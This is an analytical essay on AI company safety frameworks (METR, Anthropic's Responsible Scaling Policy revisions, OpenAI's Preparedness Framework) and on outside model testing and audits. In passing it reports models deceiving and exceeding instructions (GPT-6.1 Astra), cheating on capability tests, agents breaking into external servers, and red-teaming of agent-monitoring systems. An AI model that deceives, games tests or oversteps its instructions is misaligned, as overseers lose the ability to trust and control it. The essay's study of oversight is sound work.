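In September 2023 METR listed five things a good framework should contain. Limits are the signs of dangerous capability that would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models. Protections are the safeguards a company needs to contain the danger. Evaluation means testing models early enough to notice one approaching a limit. Response is what the company does if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, and METR wanted companies to be prepared to pause. Accountability means that outsiders can check whether the company keeps its promises, and that the company does not change them hastily or in secret.

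METR gave the example of a model that could help people make biological weapons. The company developing it would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from taking the model. If it could not stop users, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to avoid developing more models with the same ability until its security improved. For capabilities that might lead to human extinction, METR suggested that a framework could promise an indefinite pause.

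METR's exception for a company whose rivals pressed ahead dangerously required the company to campaign hard for regulation first. The company then had to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the exception, and keep working with governments on limits that would apply to every developer.

METR warned that researchers might not be able to build tests that reliably caught early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

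### Who adopted frameworks, and when

Anthropic published its framework a week before METR published the general proposal. AGORA, a database of AI policies, dates OpenAI's first version to December of the same year in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) |
| September 26, 2023 | METR publishes its proposal |
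| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes a test version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework, and sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish one |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework and xAI publishes a draft |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes a finished version |
| End of 2025 | Twelve companies have frameworks |

METR had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong framework within a few months. Two did so within three months, if their frameworks count as reasonably strong. METR also expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers would set for themselves.

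### How the texts compare

The table sets METR's proposal beside Anthropic's earlier and current policies and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version the company adopted in April 2025.

| Component | METR, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023–2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Signs that further scaling is unsafe | Capability thresholds, with safeguard levels set out two steps ahead | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI, one for automated research | Two levels of danger, High and Critical |
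| Protections | Whatever contains the risk | Required safeguards for each level | Promises current safeguards, and recommends stronger ones to the whole industry | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Evaluation | Tests that give early warning | Full tests every three months, later every six | A report on overall risk every three to six months | OpenAI assesses models against both levels |
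| Response | Pause if protections are not ready | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Promises delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals | No release at High, and safeguards during development at Critical, until the risk is low enough |
| Accountability | Outside checks, and open changes | A responsible officer, and published overviews of test results | The same officer, a public log of changes, and outside review of some reports | An internal group advises, executives decide and a board committee oversees |

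OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether their safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, executives can reject the internal safety group's advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer make the final decision in ordinary cases. METR had wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a company was keeping its commitments.

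The most important difference between the two current policies is that OpenAI's promises depend on how dangerous the model is, while Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on what competitors are doing. But OpenAI has some flexibility too, because its framework, like several others, takes into account the risk that rivals' models already pose.

### What Anthropic loosened before 2026

Anthropic began to relax its framework well before the February 2026 rewrite. In October 2024, when it prepared version 2.0, it reviewed the framework's first year and disclosed lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. One set of tests was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

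The company judged that none of these lapses had posed much risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It argued that the three-month deadlines had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. These are good reasons to change the rules, but the changes also show how easily a company can loosen a voluntary rule that conflicts with its practice.

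The same revision, in October 2024, made it easier for Anthropic to lower its standards because of competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The revised policy allowed it whenever a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This made Anthropic's promise to pause much weaker sixteen months before the company dropped it.

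In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before it built models at the level below. Two months later it weakened the security standard for ASL-3, the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it activated that month. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a stolen model was a less likely route to such weapons than a jailbreak that many people could use. That may be right, but the company made the change just before the standard took effect.

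Version 2.0 also added requirements, including written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. Until 2026, some revisions fixed problems, some added requirements and some weakened earlier commitments.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates Anthropic's own commitments, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The commitments include keeping the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones. The recommendations include protecting the most dangerous models at roughly Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Under the old policy, Anthropic had treated this level of security as its own future obligation.

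Anthropic has replaced its old pause commitment with a promise to delay development and release in two situations. The promise covers only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

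In the case between these two, which worries people most, a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic has promised to explain its decision in that case, but not to delay. Its Risk Reports, a new series published every three to six months, must state when it considers industry-wide risk high and is going ahead partly because others would anyway. Such a report must describe the competition and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation, and if this reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

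Anthropic kept a weaker form of METR's exception. The company must still be open about the danger, but it no longer has to exhaust the alternatives before going ahead.

The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Within six weeks the company had met two of them by launching research projects on unusually strong security and writing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the security goal with more detailed ones. Both goals were modest, so the Roadmap will be a better test of the company once harder ones fall due, such as finding jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty.

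### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that risk depends on every developer. If one company stops to add safeguards while the others continue, it says, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Askell and colleagues described this collective action problem in 2019. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected it to become a problem, so outsiders never saw what Anthropic would have done in that situation.

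The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI developers. A company in its position would find that easy to believe, and its rivals could say the same about themselves.

Another reason is that the test results were unclear, which confirmed METR's warning about evaluation. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty weakened its case for asking others to do the same.

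Anthropic also argues that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Williams and Freund explain that crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks there is an even chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If it denies this and outsiders later prove it wrong, it loses 20 in trust, so a denial has an expected loss of 10. The company does better to declare the crossing if it then has to add filters that cost 5, but to deny it if it then has to accept a pause that costs 100. A very demanding response can therefore give a company a reason to evaluate its model less honestly.

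Anthropic faced a decision of this kind on February 10, two weeks before it released version 3. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of what the written case would have covered. Version 3 then removed the threshold.

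Supporters of the change can cite this as an example of the pressure the old policy created. Critics can reply that Anthropic removed a limit just as its models were reaching it. Having an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold could also have removed the incentive, without changing what the policy required once a model crossed it.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that the incentive to deny that a model has reached a dangerous level is not overwhelming. In August, OpenAI reported early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. But OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at that level, and the company evidently believed it could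 provide them. The incentive to deny should be stronger when a company believes it can comply only by stopping.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that version 3 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The text of the old policy supports him, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

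Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) replies that the old policy had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both men describe the old policy accurately, but the commitment appeared in the opening summary and the exception in a footnote. Someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic could reasonably have relied on the summary. Encouraging people to depend on a promise can also harm them even if the company has the right to revise it.

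Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3 and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its pause commitment and pause, which would have let others overtake it; keep the commitment and use the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding; or drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They consider the third option the best. Losing the commitment troubled them less than it troubled others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

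They still see a drawback, because releasing a model after promising not to would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. If Anthropic instead calls the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifies going ahead, that will not have the same effect. They also name promises that would have put little burden on Anthropic, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic argues against unilateral commitments because of the burden they impose, which does not explain why it left out the ones that impose little.

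### Which components lost force

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy added the danger that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all mention of cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under assessment but never made a formal category. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. Dropping cyber operations soon looked badly timed, because Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about hacking that spring and OpenAI's Astra later crossed a cyber threshold.

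Later revisions changed what counts as crossing a threshold. In February, a model crossed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if it could "significantly help" a capable team cause a disaster far worse than COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to replace a kind of expertise that only hundreds of people in the world have, but the disaster need only be comparable to COVID-19.

The threshold for automated research has changed more often. By July, Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic measures progress by multiplying the growth in computing power by the gain in efficiency. If each normally triples in a year, progress is ninefold, and doubling the pace means making two years' progress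 in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

The July revision settled a difficult case, in which AI systems doing research only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without these systems, and they bring it back up to ninefold. They have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, since ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall pace is the same as before. Anthropic would not consider the second condition met, because a steady trend might continue. This is a defensible test for runaway acceleration. It also matters a great deal for accountability, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, and its firmest promise of outside review, apply only to models that cross this threshold.

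The framework has its best record on protections. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for ASL-3 with four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It activated the safeguards seven months later, and version 3.4 of the framework requires filters at least as robust as the first ones. By Anthropic's own account, the framework made these safeguards a condition of launching a model. The company might have built filters without a framework, but a published plan followed by working safeguards is much better evidence of substantive adoption than a policy alone. However, Anthropic weakened its obligation to build stronger protections later.

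Evaluation has become more informative but harder to check. A Risk Report must explain how the model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and it also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significantly greater risks. Williams and Freund know of no other company that does this in a structured way. Outsiders could have caught Anthropic missing a three-month deadline or a sixfold margin, but they will find it much harder to show that an argument about overall risk is wrong.

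The response component became clearly weaker. Anthropic replaced a general duty to stop with two conditional duties to stop and a duty to explain. Since April, its policy has also stated that it may pause in other circumstances if it sees fit, which it was always free to do.

Anthropic's accountability improved on balance, at least on paper. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Since July Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction. In the same revision, it stopped promising to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show it to at least 200 employees. It can also wait to publish a new version of the policy until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. Anthropic has issued four new versions since February.

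Overall, Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already paying for and dropped those that might have cost it far more later, as the competitive cost hypothesis predicts. Reputation may also have contributed, because removing a working filter would attract more criticism than withdrawing a promise about models that do not exist yet. The technical difficulty was also real, so the pattern does not show that the company cared only about money.

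### What other companies have done since

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause pledges, but they may not have been following Anthropic, since all four companies faced the same competition.

Companies have also begun to separate their voluntary promises from their legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet California and EU requirements. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go further than the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Leaving the more ambitious promises out of the document that California can enforce may protect a company if it fails to keep them.

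OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Safety cases, which the aviation and nuclear industries use, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards that begin in research, where the company confines models to closed environments, and continue through internal use to public release.

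On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), every developer would have to show at each agreed threshold that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a company would pass it.

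This applies METR's idea to the whole industry and resembles Anthropic's recommendations. Both companies now argue that the most expensive commitments make sense only if their competitors accept them too. They may be right, but this also means that neither has to meet those commitments until the others agree.

### Has a framework stopped a release?

OpenAI's Critical threshold came closest to doing so. OpenAI published its early evidence about Astra in August, shortly after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as reasons for stronger monitoring and security. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and described this as a competitive sacrifice. If the framework contributed to that decision, this is an example of a conditional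 commitment actually slowing a company down. But the break-in gave OpenAI good reason to pause even without a framework.

The threshold did not delay Astra's release for long. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra in September, the same month it confirmed the Critical rating. The framework affected the terms of the release more than whether it happened. ASL-3 had a similar effect at Anthropic, which added filters and kept releasing models.

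On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

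OpenAI gave up a valuable model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which people expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The loss was smaller than it would have been a few months earlier, because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and OpenAI had released two more models the previous week. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would have annoyed customers.

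The date suggests that OpenAI may have acted partly to look responsible. The next day, AI executives met President Trump in Washington and signed the White House Accord, and OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases on the same day that it confirmed the decision. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and companies that want publicity usually make the announcement themselves.

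OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is also weak evidence that safety frameworks work. Jain's reasons were about the model's behaviour, specifically deception and overreach, while the High and Critical thresholds are based on what a model can do. OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, even though it had crossed the highest of those thresholds. If the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was OpenAI's own judgement, the company could lower it for a later model without breaking any published commitment.

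## Outside testing and audits: access, independence and consequences

A company that judges its own models can relax its standards without anyone noticing. Outside testing makes this harder, but only if the testers see enough and can report what they find. Two companies may both advertise independent testing even though they agreed to very different terms with their testers.

### What the GPT-4 testers could not examine

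Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC Evals, now METR, test whether the model could gain power or resources on its own. The testers worked with several early versions but did not have access to the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. They also could not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. OpenAI disclosed both limits when it released GPT-4 and wrote that a reliable judgement would require fine-tuning and tests of the final version.

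METR's testers had no power over what happened after they tested GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that they worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what they found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the release. METR said it should not be considered to have audited the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. It nonetheless described the company as "committed to independent auditing". OpenAI planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

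### Who tests models now

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen), which METR tested without their developers' involvement. METR also reviews companies' own risk reports and tests the systems they use to monitor their AI agents.

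Other evaluators specialise in particular risks, such as deception (Apollo Research) and biological dangers (SecureBio). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety testing of frontier models. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report that recommended outside audits.

The largest government tester is the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and found problems that the companies then fixed. Governments publish little about such tests, although the British institute publishes more than most.

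### Five terms that decide whether a test constrains a company

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | The company picks and pays the evaluator, and can replace it after a harsh report. | Someone else appoints or pays the evaluator. |
| Access | The evaluator sees an early version, through the interface customers use. | The evaluator sees the final version, a version without safeguards, internal records and staff. |
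| Time | The evaluator has a few days before launch. | The evaluator has weeks or months, and returns when the model changes. |
| Publication | The company must approve the report. | The company can remove secrets but not conclusions. |
| Consequences | The company can ignore the result. | A serious finding delays release until the company resolves it. |

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but a company can still decline to invite it back. METR avoided this problem in its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download them without permission, but it had no inside information from the developer. Anthropic has a stronger rule on paper, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers when an outside review of a Risk Report is required.

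Access has improved since 2023. In February 2025 METR still received only an earlier version of GPT-4.5, with some technical information and a selection of OpenAI's own test results. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, and could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This text can help reveal whether a model is cheating on a test or deliberately doing badly. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

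Better access did not give METR a clear measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR tries to estimate the length of software task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones, relying partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI.

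OpenAI gave METR one week with GPT-4.5. Testers have had longer to examine how companies monitor the agents they use internally. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week tests: one of part of Anthropic's monitoring, published in March 2026, and a joint test by METR and Redwood Research of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October. Both found previously unknown weaknesses. Three weeks is long for AI testing but short compared with the months aviation regulators take to certify an aircraft.

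The timing of a review's publication also matters. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report in October and November. Anthropic may have received the comments earlier, but the public could not use them to judge what the company did in the meantime.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The 2025 report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed: details of questions METR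 had put to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said the removals did not affect the conclusions.

Anthropic has allowed a stronger check on what it withholds. In early 2026 it gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR reviewed two successive versions and published both reviews, with an account of how they differed. An evaluator that has read the full text can tell the public whether the company cut anything important, as METR did in October when it disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted from another assessment.

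None of the public accounts of these tests mentions evaluators having the power to delay a release, but evaluators can still influence a company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The outside test may have prompted the change, though the break-in at Hugging Face had given OpenAI another reason to make it.

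A contract could attach consequences to the grades METR already uses. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report, METR grades both the reasoning and the information behind each claim. The worst grade, "Critical issue(s)", means METR found a problem severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR did not give that grade in this review. A company could promise to delay a release whenever an evaluator gives it.

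METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models appear to behave better, outsiders will need to know whether they have improved or have become better at hiding what they do. METR thinks nobody can determine this by testing a model before release without deep access to the company's internal systems.

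### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who tests only the main product might correctly judge it safe but miss a more dangerous model that staff use internally. A company might also protect its public service well but store its models where a thief could reach them. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as verifying a company's safety and security claims and comparing its practices with relevant standards, using deep but secure access to non-public information.

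The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some internal information | Deliberate concealment, or systems nobody told them about | $300,000–$600,000 |
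| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the model's inner workings, internal documents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside their sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new forms of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

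At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they cannot check. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at this level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They hoped AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for situations as demanding as checking compliance with an arms control treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat.

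Audit fees are tiny for companies that spend billions on computing. An audit hurts a company's competitive position mostly by taking staff time, risking leaks, and causing delay or embarrassment if the result is bad. A company can avoid most of this harm by keeping the audit shallow, so hiring an auditor shows little about how much scrutiny it has accepted.

The paper makes eight recommendations. The most important is a body to audit the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments could also require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. Legal protection would make researchers who test models in good faith less afraid of lawsuits or of losing their accounts. The paper also recommends that philanthropists, governments and companies fund research that would make the two highest levels achievable.

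Auditors need a standard to audit against, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have their own policies. A company with an undemanding policy could pass a rigorous audit just by following it. Auditors could also compare the company with industry best practice, but the industry has not agreed on what that is. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, though that does not make their proposals wrong.

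### When the examined company pays

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, and it rewarded its staff for keeping clients satisfied. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which limited the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work.

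Companies still pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for careless work and box-ticking. Auditors also have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, although the public tends to assume that a clean audit rules it out.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because the firms that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 set up an office in the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the agencies every year. Congress also told the commission to study having a public body choose which agency rates some products, so that issuers could not shop for a good rating. The commission completed the study but did not adopt the system. In both industries, governments added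 supervision but still let the examined firms pay their examiners.

AI auditors also have few potential clients, which makes it harder for them to stay independent. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked for all six companies in the White House Accord and no one else, and charged each the same, would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. A large accounting firm has many other clients but less expertise in AI.

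Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they examine, and that people who move between auditing and AI companies wait before working on an audit. They suggest that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits, instead of the company being audited. They wanted progress on changing who pays by the end of 2026 but did not recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence about which works. METR's position suggests that this change would not be enough. An evaluator that takes no fees can still lose its access, so it also needs a right to return after an unfavourable report.

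### Insurers as a source of scrutiny

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a financial reason to find out how likely it is. It can charge careful companies less, make cover conditional on certain precautions, monitor its customers and refuse claims from those that broke the rules. But insurance also creates moral hazard, where a company takes less care because the insurer will pay.

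Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurance has the most potential to reduce risk when a company would not bear the full cost of an accident, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm. It can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year. A precaution that costs $400 million a year would halve the risk. It would reduce expected harm by $1 billion a year but save the company only $100 million, so a company acting only in its own interest would not take it.

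Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $100 billion of cover, and the insurer charges its expected payout. The premium is $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The company saves $500 million by spending $400 million, so it takes the precaution. It would not have bought this cover voluntarily, because the premium is far higher than its own expected loss. If the insurer cannot tell whether the company has taken the precaution, the premium is the same either way and the incentive disappears. Insurers therefore need the same access to inside information as auditors.

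Insurers have sometimes made matters worse. Trout cites cases in which they charged too little to win customers from each other, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. He therefore favours a single specialised insurer that covers the major AI developers for catastrophes only. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each developer would share the cost of the others' accidents. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires one. He would not let a developer meet that requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns, because the risk would stay with the developer.

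Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about catastrophes. They expect insurers to be most useful for the ordinary risks of using AI, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Trout is one of that paper's many authors. He works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund his article. The disagreement is partly about whether an insurer can set a sensible price for covering a disaster that has never happened. Because of the uncertainty, some insurers have moved to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

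### Why companies limit access

In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and both are also reasons to limit what outside testers can see. An evaluator that works for several developers could pass one's secrets to another. Anyone who stole a model from an evaluator could use it without the safeguards its developer had built. Privacy law and export controls also restrict who may see some information.

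METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

Evaluators can reduce the risk considerably. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies can also require testers to work on company premises or on monitored computers, as firms do when they let a potential buyer examine their accounts. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a protected computing environment that hides each side's material from the other, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

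Evaluators also need to keep their questions confidential, because a company that trains a model on them makes the next test less informative. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they won't do this.

Confidentiality is a good reason to control who sees a document and to remove technical details before publication. METR itself thinks it very reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets. Confidentiality is a much weaker reason for a company to control an evaluator's conclusions, because the evaluator can usually say that a safeguard is inadequate without explaining how it works. If they disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator could read the passage and decide.

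### The auditors due by December 31, 2026

The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but they have told the public little about the terms. The schedule Stan reports requires each company to "hire an external auditor" without specifying how to choose one, what the auditor may see or whether anyone will publish the results. The Accord gives the auditors no power over releases. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the signing that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

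The companies' minimum standards for their safety controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor hired in December could help make the standards specific enough to check. But a company could also hire an auditor first and then write standards it knows it can meet.

Some companies may name an evaluator they already work with, such as METR, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Such evaluators know the companies' systems and could start quickly, so the audits would not be merely symbolic. But the Accord would have added little unless the evaluators also gained new rights.

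The contracts, or published summaries of them, would be the best early evidence. A substantive contract would let the auditor examine internal and public models, interview staff without a manager present, and publish its conclusions without the company's approval. It would also last several years, or require the board to explain publicly why it had replaced an auditor. By the paper's estimates, an AAL-2 audit takes months, so one that ends within a few weeks has probably reached only AAL-1.

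Outsiders should also look for unfavourable findings. Six audits of new and hastily written controls ought to find some faults, so six clean reports would suggest that the auditors had not looked hard or could not publish what they saw. If an auditor reports that a control has failed, outsiders can see whether the company delays a launch to fix it and whether it rehires the auditor the following year.
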